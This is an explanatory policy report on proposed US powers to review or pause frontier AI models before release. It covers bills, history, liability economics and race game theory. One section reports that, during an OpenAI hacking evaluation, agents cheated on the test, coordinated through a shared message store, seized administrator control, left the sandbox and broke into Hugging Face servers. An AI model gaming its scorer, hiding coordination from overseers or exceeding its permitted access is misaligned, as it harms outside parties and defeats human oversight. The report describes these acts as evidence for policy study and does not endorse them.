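# Government Power to Pause or Review AI Before Release, and the Competition Such Rules Must Overcome

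## What a power to pause or review AI would cover

A power to pause or review AI is a legal authority that lets a public body examine an advanced AI model before its public release, hold it back, suspend it in an emergency, or stop a whole class of AI development. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. A handful of companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and they have competitors in China. Here, "developers" means the companies that train these models, not the many firms that use them or build products on them. As of 4 December 2026, no US statute gave any authority the power to pause or review AI. Several bills in Congress would create one, and in June the federal government held back models from two developers without such a statute.

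How much such a power covers depends largely on the point in a model's life at which it takes hold.

### The life of a model

The first stage is training, in which a neural network repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text, code and images, and software adjusts the network's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) after each error. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. An authority can step in before training starts, because the developer has to plan the run, secure the chips and arrange the electricity well in advance. However, nobody knows at that stage exactly what the finished model will be able to do.

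The network this produces predicts text well but follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on sample answers, people's ratings of its replies, and tasks with checkable results, such as programming problems. Much of a model's skill at long, independent work comes from this further training. An official who approves the original plan does so before the model exists, so an authority that wants to catch new abilities as they emerge has to ask for results during training.

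Testing comes next, though in practice it overlaps with training. The developer's staff and outside specialists try to find out whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks or slip out of human control. Review before release relies on this testing for evidence, and the authority can read the developer's results or run its own tests. But a test can itself do harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent (a program that uses a model to act on its own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began during an internal evaluation and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, Broadband Breakfast reported in *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A review just before release would have come too late to prevent it.

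Internal use raises the same difficulty. A developer often uses a new model for its own coding and research before anyone outside can buy it, so the most capable system at that time may be one the public has never seen. A rule that applies only to release would not cover this use. Some proposals go further. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

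Release, which the bills call deployment, takes two forms. Most leading developers keep a model's parameters on their own computers and sell access through an app or a programming interface, sometimes to a few trusted partners first. They can withdraw such a model within hours. Others publish the parameters for anyone to download. These open-weight models cannot be recalled, because copies sit on machines that neither the developer nor the government controls. For open-weight models, a check before release is therefore far more useful than a power to suspend afterwards.

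Models also change after release. A developer may retrain its model, connect it to a web browser or a bank account, or loosen the restrictions on what it will answer. Other companies retrain it for their own purposes. Any rule has to define how much a model can change before it counts as a new one and must go through the process again. Too low a threshold would leave officials reviewing weekly updates, while too high a threshold would let a developer get a modest model cleared and then keep improving it without another review.

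### Four powers

Pre-release review requires a developer to give a government office, or a body the government appoints, access to the finished model and usually its test results some time before release. The reviewers may or may not have the power to block a release. If they don't, review yields only information and perhaps some pressure on the developer. The federal scheme of June 2026 is voluntary and gives reviewers no power to block. Developers may let the government examine certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, by the law firm Taft. A clause in the order also bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

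Under an approval rule, or licensing, a developer may not train a model, or may not release it, until an authority gives permission. The developer must apply and provide evidence that the model is safe enough, as drug makers do for new drugs. If officials cannot decide, the model stays blocked, whereas under a review with blocking power it could go ahead once the review period ended.

An emergency power lets the developer work freely until something goes wrong or is about to. The authority then finds that there is a danger and orders the developer to suspend or restrict a particular model temporarily. The developer must be able to shut the model down to comply, so some bills would require companies to maintain a "kill switch". The European Commission already has a related power under the EU's AI Act to restrict or recall a general-purpose model.

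Under a moratorium, every developer stops a defined kind of work, such as training above a certain size, either for a fixed time or until stated conditions are met. No official judges individual models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, contains a conditional moratorium that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against the risks.

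| Power | When it applies | Who must act | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-release review | After training, before release | The developer, by handing over the model | Release goes ahead once the review period ends |
| Approval rule | Before training, before release, or both | The developer, by applying for permission | The model stays unbuilt or unreleased |
| Emergency order | At any stage the law names, once danger appears | The authority, by making a finding | The developer carries on |
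| Moratorium | Usually before training | The legislature, once, for every developer | The halt runs until its term or conditions end |

Legislators can combine these. The FRONTIER Act joins continuing assessment by licensed private bodies to an emergency power, for example.

All four delay a developer, and the main objection to them is that rivals may not face the same delay. A company that waits for an official may lose customers, staff and investors to one that does not, and a country whose companies wait may lose its lead to another country, which in American debate nearly always means China. On this view, the rule only changes who builds the dangerous model. President Trump made the national version of this argument on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI because he did not want "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead" (quoted in *Trump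 Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, from the newsletter binarybreakaway, 2026).

### What 10^26 operations means

Most proposals try to limit their burdens to a few large companies, usually through a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the rule applies. American bills repeatedly set the threshold at 10^26 operations, or a hundred trillion trillion additions or multiplications of two numbers.

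Engineers estimate the total for a training run with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that the developer splits the training text into. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the software works out how to correct it, which gives the factor of six. Training a model with one trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 operations, or just over 10^26.

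Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs about 10^15 such operations a second at its peak and perhaps 40 percent of that in real training. At the training rate, a single chip would need nearly 8,000 years to reach the threshold, and 20,000 chips would need a little under five months. The threshold is meant to be too high for a university or ordinary business to reach by accident. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* described the same figure in an earlier bill as a deliberately high bar, meant to leave routine commercial AI alone.

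Computing thresholds appeal to legislators because a developer can calculate how much computing a training run will use before it begins, when nobody can yet test the model. But that amount may be a poor guide to how dangerous the model is, and a governor of California thought it was.

### From the pause letter to the summer of 2026

The modern argument over these powers dates from 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. Its signatories included Elon Musk and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but no leading laboratory stopped.

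Two months later, on 16 May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made a narrower proposal to a Senate subcommittee. He proposed an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. Congress did not act on it. That October, President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report to the government on training runs above 10^26 operations and to share their safety test results, but it gave no official the power to stop a release.

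California came closest to a binding law when its legislature passed SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, in August 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol before training, keep the ability to shut the model down completely, hire outside auditors every year, and refrain from release if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing the state's approval, and the state's attorney general could have sued over a breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, even though a smaller specialised model might be just as dangerous, and that its rules did not depend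 on whether anyone was using the model in a high-risk setting. A year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law based on disclosure.

The federal government moved in the opposite direction. Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and the law firm Linklaters, in *New U.S. AI executive order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security* (2026), read this as a sign that he wanted lighter regulation. Some Republicans then wanted to ban state AI laws for ten years, but the Senate rejected the idea by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July 2025. Trump responded in December with an order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Broadband Breakfast reported in *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

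New AI capabilities led the Trump administration to change its position in 2026. That spring, Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how good a model had become at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The administration drafted an order on government access to such models, but Trump withdrew it in May amid worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). He signed a revised version on 2 June. The scheme was voluntary, but it was still a marked change for an administration that had resisted nearly every such proposal.

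OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on 21 July, and two days later members of the House introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. The Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power, but it might not have covered the breach that drew so much attention to the bill, because it excludes incidents that occur within structured testing and applies only to systems that a company offers to others.

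On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for a slower pace. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with him, but Trump did not. Two days later Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them, and he called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", according to *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* by WLRN, a Florida public radio station. Later that month he signed an accord with six technology companies. The accord is voluntary, gives the government no power to stop anything, and relies on internal and external auditors whom the companies themselves engage. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the external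 auditors by the end of the year.

### The position on 4 December 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. The *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports margins of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. AI was part of the reason they won. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress.

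Republicans run both chambers until the new members take their seats on 3 January 2027. Representative Ted Lieu hopes to pass his Kill Switch Act, which is still in committee, before then. Representative Jay Obernolte, the Republican who wrote the FRONTIER Act, said that House Republicans also hoped to approve an AI bill from the summer in that time. It would give a federal centre for AI standards and testing a basis in law and $100 million a year. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026), in *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, described this as an attempt to lock in weak regulation before the Democrats arrive. Any bill that has not become law by 3 January lapses, and its sponsors have to start again.

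The FRONTIER Act has made little formal progress. One of its sponsors pressed for a committee vote in September, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. As of 9 September, the *FRONTIER Act* record (2026) on the bill-tracking service LegiScan listed no action after the referral to committee on 23 July, and later press reports mention a rewrite but no hearing or vote. On 19 November the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, released an outline of a new version. The original would have barred states from adding certain duties of their own, while hers would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. Obernolte has not signed on, and Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without him. That would make the bill less promising, because a Democratic majority would lack the Republican votes it needs.

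Most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority hold up a bill indefinitely. The Democrats have 56 seats, so they need four Republicans even if they all vote together. Trump, who stays in office until January 2029, responded to the election with a picture of a red cap bearing the word "VETO", according to the Associated Press report *Democrats win the US House and Senate*. Overriding a veto is much harder than overcoming a filibuster because it takes two thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

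Democrats disagree on how to regulate AI. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants independent audits before release. Others prefer a federal charter like those banks hold, or want developers held liable for harm their systems cause. The Associated Press, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), reported on 4 December that there was no clear consensus about which ideas could make it into a final bill. In *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026), a forecast on the directory Legal 500, a law firm judged that comprehensive legislation may not pass unless there is a major AI incident. Without one, it said, a stand-alone AI bill would need bipartisan support or to be included in a bill Congress has to pass anyway, such as the annual defence bill.

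## The arguments for and against giving government the power

Some Democrats would rather make developers pay for the harm their systems cause than have officials examine models in advance. The main argument for giving government the power starts from a limit of such payments.

### Harm to outsiders

A developer that releases a model collects the revenue, but much of the damage from a disaster would fall on people who never dealt with the company. Economists call this an external harm. The usual remedy is liability. If courts make a company compensate its victims, it has a reason to count their losses as its own. The argument for going further runs as follows:

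- Premise 1: A release can harm outsiders by far more than the developer is worth.
- Premise 2: No company can pay more than it has, so it treats any larger liability as if it equalled its assets.
- Premise 3: A company that discounts harm in this way will release some models that do more expected harm than good.
- Conclusion: Someone who counts the whole harm should be able to stop a release.

The economist Steven Shavell described the problem of limited assets in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). He pointed out that a person with $30,000 treats an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. He also imagined an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses because the utility could never lose more than its $100 million.

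Suppose a release would earn a developer $1 billion and carries a 1 percent chance of doing $200 billion in harm to others, of which the developer could pay at most $50 billion. The expected results are:

Developer: $1 billion − (1% × $50 billion) = a gain of $0.5 billion

Society: $1 billion − (1% × $200 billion) = a loss of $1 billion

The developer releases the model because it expects to profit. It would do so at any risk below 2 percent, even though society loses at any risk above 0.5 percent. Because its assets are limited, the developer also has less incentive to make the model safer. A $0.5 billion precaution that halved the risk would reduce society's expected harm by $1 billion but the developer's expected loss by only $0.25 billion, so a developer considering only its own finances would not pay for it.

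These sums count the developer's profit as the only benefit. If customers also gained $2 billion in value beyond what they paid, society would gain overall and blocking the release would be a mistake. So the argument shows that a developer's judgement can be badly skewed, but not that any particular model should be blocked.

The largest developers can also pay a great deal. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought it extremely unlikely that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon would fail to meet a judgment of $20 billion, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. That is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one firm, but only a tenth of the harm in the example. Smaller private developers were in a weaker position, because most of their assets were software, brands and staff. Trout also found the economy "largely uninsured" against AI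 catastrophes, because existing policies exclude such things as war-like acts and failures of critical infrastructure. For the biggest companies, he expects inability to pay to matter less than the race for market share, overconfidence, and competitors' ability to benefit from safety research they didn't pay for. Yet most of the bills in Congress exempt small developers, for which the argument from limited assets is strongest.

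Some lawyers think that better liability rules could close the gap. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects the view that lawsuits should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives. A post from the Institute for Law & AI describes how courts could add punitive damages when a model causes a smaller accident that might have been a catastrophe. In its example, a developer has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe with $150 billion in damages it could not pay, so it escapes $1.5 billion in expected liability. If smaller accidents of the same kind were ten times as likely, an extra $15 billion in damages for each would make up the difference, and the developer could afford that. The post acknowledges that the scheme fails if the catastrophe comes without a smaller accident first.

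Negligence rules partly help. A company that takes proper care owes nothing, and Shavell found that this gives even a company with modest assets a strong reason to be careful. But because a careful company pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, the rule does not discourage releases that are too dangerous even when handled carefully. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) proposes stronger liability for AI developers but concludes that regulation is also needed, because lawsuits come after the harm.

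### Releases that nobody can undo

Nobody can recall a model once its developer has released the weights or a thief has copied them. A mistaken release of this kind is permanent, while a model delayed by mistake can still be released later, so it makes sense to risk more mistaken delays to avoid such releases.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons for government involvement: models spread quickly, dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use. The paper, whose contributors included staff from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, predicts that self-regulation will fall short. It considers licensing but also warns against stifling innovation.

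How much a delay achieves is open to dispute. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but AI has no such bottleneck. They argue that the main AI techniques are well known and that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months at most. After the July incident, OpenAI similarly wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that many outside models, including open-source ones, would soon reach comparable capabilities.

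This leaves a case for a short hold on the first model to have a dangerous new ability, but a poor case for trying to keep that ability out of circulation for good. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves accept that testing before release could give defenders more time. The extra time helps only if defenders use it, for instance to repair the software flaws that the model can find. Theft is harder to deal with because a thief can take an unreleased model, so a review before release can address it only if the review also covers the developer's security.

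### Harm before release

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face supports a separate argument, because OpenAI never intended to release the model mainly responsible. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

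OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, so some may have been impossible. Agents that got stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. From 8 July they left each other messages in an internal software store that they could all reach, and some got onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

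Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions online, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, but it didn't, so the break-in did not improve their scores. METR looked only at the days around the attack, gave OpenAI the right to redact non-public information, and relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

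OpenAI could have acted sooner. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, the security team found that agents had taken administrator control of the software store. The team made repairs, and testing resumed on 7 July. Another alert came on 19 July, and the next day OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face, which had announced an intrusion on 16 July. Since then Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

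The argument from these events is:

- Premise 1: A model can harm outsiders while its developer is still training or testing it.
- Premise 2: The developer's own staff may see the signs and misjudge them.
- Premise 3: An authority whose powers begin at release has no means of stepping in.
- Conclusion: A power meant to prevent such harm has to cover training, testing and internal use.

The incident is good evidence that models can do harm during testing and that staff can misjudge the warnings. The damage described was limited and of a kind that courts can deal with, so it is not evidence of catastrophe. Alabama's attorney general has already sent OpenAI a subpoena. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. If so, the agents were more dangerous during the test than they would have been as a product, and a review before release would come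 when the danger was lower.

An official might not have done any better, since OpenAI's staff had full access and still let the test run. A duty to report such signs as they appeared might have helped in May or June, if the reports went to someone with the authority to stop the test and no stake in finishing it.

### What officials do not know

Critics reply that the developer should decide, because officials know less about a model than the people who built it and would make worse decisions. Economists take this argument seriously. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, put differences in knowledge first among four considerations in choosing between liability and regulation. The others were whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they might never face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

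But knowing more does not lead to a better decision if the person deciding has reason to ignore most of the harm. The developer in the example knows the risk exactly and releases the model anyway. An official who knew only roughly how dangerous the model was, but counted all of the harm, might decide better. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell modeled the choice between regulation and liability when regulators lack knowledge and liability is weak because companies may be unable to pay or may never be sued. He found that using both was generally better than relying on either alone.

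Government review can be worthwhile even when officials judge poorly, if the potential harm from a release is large compared with the benefits. Suppose reviewers catch only half the dangerous models and wrongly block one harmless model in ten. On the earlier figures, they would prevent $1 billion in expected harm per release and give up about $0.1 billion in benefits. If each release were instead worth $10 billion to the developer and its customers together, the wrongful blocks would cost about $1 billion, as much as the review saves, and any cost from delay would make the review a net loss.

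The objection that government knows too little about AI counts against a badly designed power, because a legislature can require developers to report what they know and can pay for expert staff. Anderljung and colleagues proposed registration, reporting and outside scrutiny partly for this reason. Ignorance does the most damage under an approval rule, where a regulator can block a model simply by failing to decide.

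### What waiting costs

Delaying a useful model withholds it from everyone who would have used it well. Anderljung and colleagues, who favour regulation, name medical and legal services among the possible benefits. The objection is sharper in computer security, because the same model can help defenders as well as attackers, and delaying it may leave a hospital's computers exposed for longer.

Kapoor and Narayanan cite a precedent for this. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders gained most from these tools, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, rejects the pair's view that AI is merely a new tool, but it also argues against slowing defensive capabilities while adversaries speed up their offensive ones.

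Giving defenders access before the public gets it would reduce this drawback, and a government could allow or require that during a review. But early access usually goes to large companies that already have security teams. Kapoor and Narayanan worry about schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies, few of which would get it.

Delay is an argument against every power to pause or review AI before release, but the length of the delay depends on how the rule is designed. A 30-day review that ends automatically delays a model by at most a month, while an approval rule with no deadline could delay it for years.

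### Political misuse

An official who can block a product worth billions has leverage over the company that makes it. Because the evidence of danger is technical and often secret, outsiders will struggle to tell an honest decision from a political one. Critics conclude that some officials will use the power to reward friends and punish opponents.

American history gives them some support. The federal government once restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a back door into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later executive action undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Kapoor and Narayanan see similar control today in the designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. They ask supporters of new powers where these would end, whether with open-weight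 models, approval of every release, or limits on where researchers may travel.

There are suspicions abroad too. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI Cyber Incident Fuels Capitol Hill Action* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told diplomats to push back against talk of an American "kill switch", after the White House restricted overseas access to some models.

Supporters can answer that the government has leverage whether or not Congress grants it this power. The holds of June 2026 are an example, which some will see as abuse and others as restraint. A statute could state the grounds for an order, limit how long it lasts, and let a court review it. Kapoor and Narayanan object to extraordinary measures partly because they bypass normal lawmaking, but that objection applies less to a power that Congress has debated and passed.

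Part of the objection still holds, because a company that expects trouble from an official may do what he wants without receiving an order, which leaves courts with no order to review. The risk of misuse is therefore to some extent a reason to oppose any power to stop a model, and a much stronger reason if the power has vague grounds and no time limit.

### Thin evidence and adaptation

Kapoor and Narayanan's broader objection is that societies can usually adapt to a dangerous technology. They first set it out in *AI as Normal Technology*, also published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The argument, in outline, is:

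- Premise 1: The evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe is thin and disputed.
- Premise 2: Societies have coped with earlier dangerous technologies by strengthening their defences.
- Premise 3: Holding models back is costly and works only for a few months.
- Conclusion: Governments should spend their effort on defences.

They call this approach resilience, meaning the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. It includes rewards for people who report software flaws, help for hospitals and power grid operators in testing their systems, and better screening of orders for synthetic biological material to make it harder for attackers to get. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

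The premise that the evidence is thin is hard to deny. Trout, who wants insurers to prepare for AI disasters, acknowledges that there is little consensus about how likely they are. The conclusion of the worked example depends on an invented figure of 1 percent. At 0.1 percent, the same release would be a good bet for society.

But a low probability does not settle the matter either. *AI as Normal Technology* describes what its authors regard as the median outcome. In the worked example, nothing goes wrong 99 times in 100, so the median outcome is harmless, but the release is still a bad bet. Adaptation also shares a weakness with punitive damages for near misses, because both work best when early harms are small enough to learn from. Resilience needs a government that can fund and coordinate it. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that Washington's record here has been underwhelming and that they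 don't expect a smooth transition.

Their case against restricting developers is also mainly about misuse. They object that such rules burden the toolmaker for what a criminal does with the tool. But the company's own agents did the damage at Hugging Face, during a test the company had set them, and no criminal was involved.

Thin evidence is a strong argument against a moratorium or permanent licensing, since either would impose large burdens before anyone knew whether they were necessary. It is a much weaker argument against a short review, which can help reduce uncertainty, and *AI as Normal Technology* makes that a leading aim of policy. Kapoor and Narayanan place voluntary pre-release testing fairly low on their scale of extraordinary measures.

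In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown for simpler reasons, saying that regulation could bankrupt the industry and that the danger was a hoax. If both were true, a slowdown would do only harm. The risk of bankruptcy is a reason to reject a rule that stops developers from selling anything for years, but a month's hold on one new model is unlikely to bankrupt them. The executives who called for a slower pace presumably didn't expect it to ruin them. And the case for a government power does not depend on AI destroying the world, because a far smaller disaster could cause more damage than a developer can pay for. Trump's objection in May, about America's lead, is a separate argument. According to WLRN, House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that AI legislation can't be rushed, which is an argument against a hasty bill.

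### Public opinion

In the first half of 2026, 65 percent of Americans surveyed by the Annenberg Public Policy Center said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports these results without the question's wording or the interview dates. It was published on 14 June, more than a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion.

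The result shows discontent with the government's record, including among a majority of the president's own party. It does not measure how many people would let an official block a release, because someone who wants stricter privacy rules or protection for jobs could also say the government has done too little. The November exit poll is no more specific, since people who said AI weighed heavily in their vote could have been on either side.

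## How competition rewards speed over caution

A developer that wants to be careful may still rush because it expects a rival to rush. In January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* (2026) and ask why coordination is so hard. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A very small game contains most of the problem.

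### Two developers and a penalty

Suppose two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can be careful and finish its safety work, or rush. The first number in each cell is what A earns, say in billions of dollars, and the second is what B earns.

| | B is careful | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 2, 8 |
| A rushes | 8, 2 | 3, 3 |

Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to rush or be careful. If B is careful, A earns 8 by rushing and 6 by being careful. If B rushes, A earns 3 by rushing and 2 by being careful. So A does better by rushing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore rush and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 6 if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to be careful doesn't solve it, because each developer would gain 2 by breaking the promise while the other kept it.

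Now let the government impose an expected penalty P on rushing. A fine of $10 billion with a 30 percent chance of detection, for example, makes P equal to 3. A developer with a careful rival compares 8 − P with 6, and a developer with a rushing rival compares 3 − P with 2. The outcome depends on the size of P:

- Below 1, both still rush, and they pay the penalty as well.
- Between 1 and 2, rushing pays only if the rival is careful, so one developer rushes and the other holds back. At a penalty of 1.5, the one that rushes earns 6.5 and the other earns 2.
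- Above 2, caution is best whatever the rival does. Both earn 6, and neither pays anything.

To deter rushed releases, a penalty would have to exceed what a developer gains by getting ahead of a careful rival, which could be billions of dollars.

If the rule covers only A, B still rushes because its incentives haven't changed. With a penalty above 1, A holds back and earns 2 while B earns 8. That is 1 less for A and 5 more for B than without the rule, and the public still gets a rushed model, so A should oppose the rule. But a rule that covers both developers, with a penalty above 2, doubles A's earnings from 3 to 6, so A should lobby for it. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita of the University of Chicago similarly says that companies that ask for industry-wide rules may simply want relief from the pressure to keep up.

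Penalties are only one way to change the numbers. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, name five conditions that make cooperation easier. Four of them correspond to the four numbers in the table:

- Shared upside: developers gain a lot if all are careful (a higher 6).
- Shared downside: they lose a lot if all rush (a lower 3).
- Low exposure: a careful developer loses little if its rival rushes (a higher 2).
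- Low advantage: a developer gains little by rushing past a careful rival (a lower 8).

The remaining condition is high trust, meaning that each developer expects the others to cooperate. Trust makes no difference in the current game, because a developer that is certain its rival will be careful still gets 8 by rushing and only 6 by being careful. If the payoff for rushing fell from 8 to 5, trust would be enough to make both developers careful.

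The table also assumes that caution is better for both developers, which isn't always true. In Han and colleagues' *To regulate or not* (2019), a careful developer pays a cost and advances at speed 1, while an unsafe one avoids that cost, advances faster, and takes a risk that falls only on itself. If that risk is small and caution is expensive, both may do better by rushing. If the 3s in the table were 7s, for instance, a penalty large enough to make both developers careful would lower their earnings from 7 to 6. The developers would then have no reason to want such a rule, though it could still be right because the table leaves out harm to everyone else.

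### Giving up safety to win

There are more than two real AI developers, and each can choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race among n teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so adding safety lowers a team's score. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

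A team receives a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team does not care who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Take the case in which nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than letting a rival win. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and each of those wins now carries an extra risk of ε. It stops cutting safety when the gain and the loss balance:

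s × e / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (e × n)

The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and his co-authors repeat the exercise for teams that know more, which gives three formulas for the chance of disaster:

- If nobody knows any team's capability: 1 − μ / (en), for μ up to en
- If each team knows only its own: 1 − μn / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), for μ up to en − e + 1
- If everyone knows every team's: 1 − μ / (e(n + 1)), for μ up to e

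With two teams, full hostility (e = 1) and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent (1 − 1/2) when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. It is 67 percent both when each team knows only its own capability (1 − 2/6) and when all capabilities are public (1 − 1/3). The next table changes one input at a time. Its last two rows also use the model's formulas for larger values of μ.

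| Case | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the hostility (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win a crowded race. Lowering hostility between teams always reduces the danger, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest doing so by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects.

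The researchers were surprised to find that the race in their model is safest when no team knows its own capability or its rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by cutting safety, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut safety to stay in front. This would be an argument against a government publishing what it learns in a review, but the model lets each team decide only once, with no chance to see what the others do and respond.

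### When developers can watch each other

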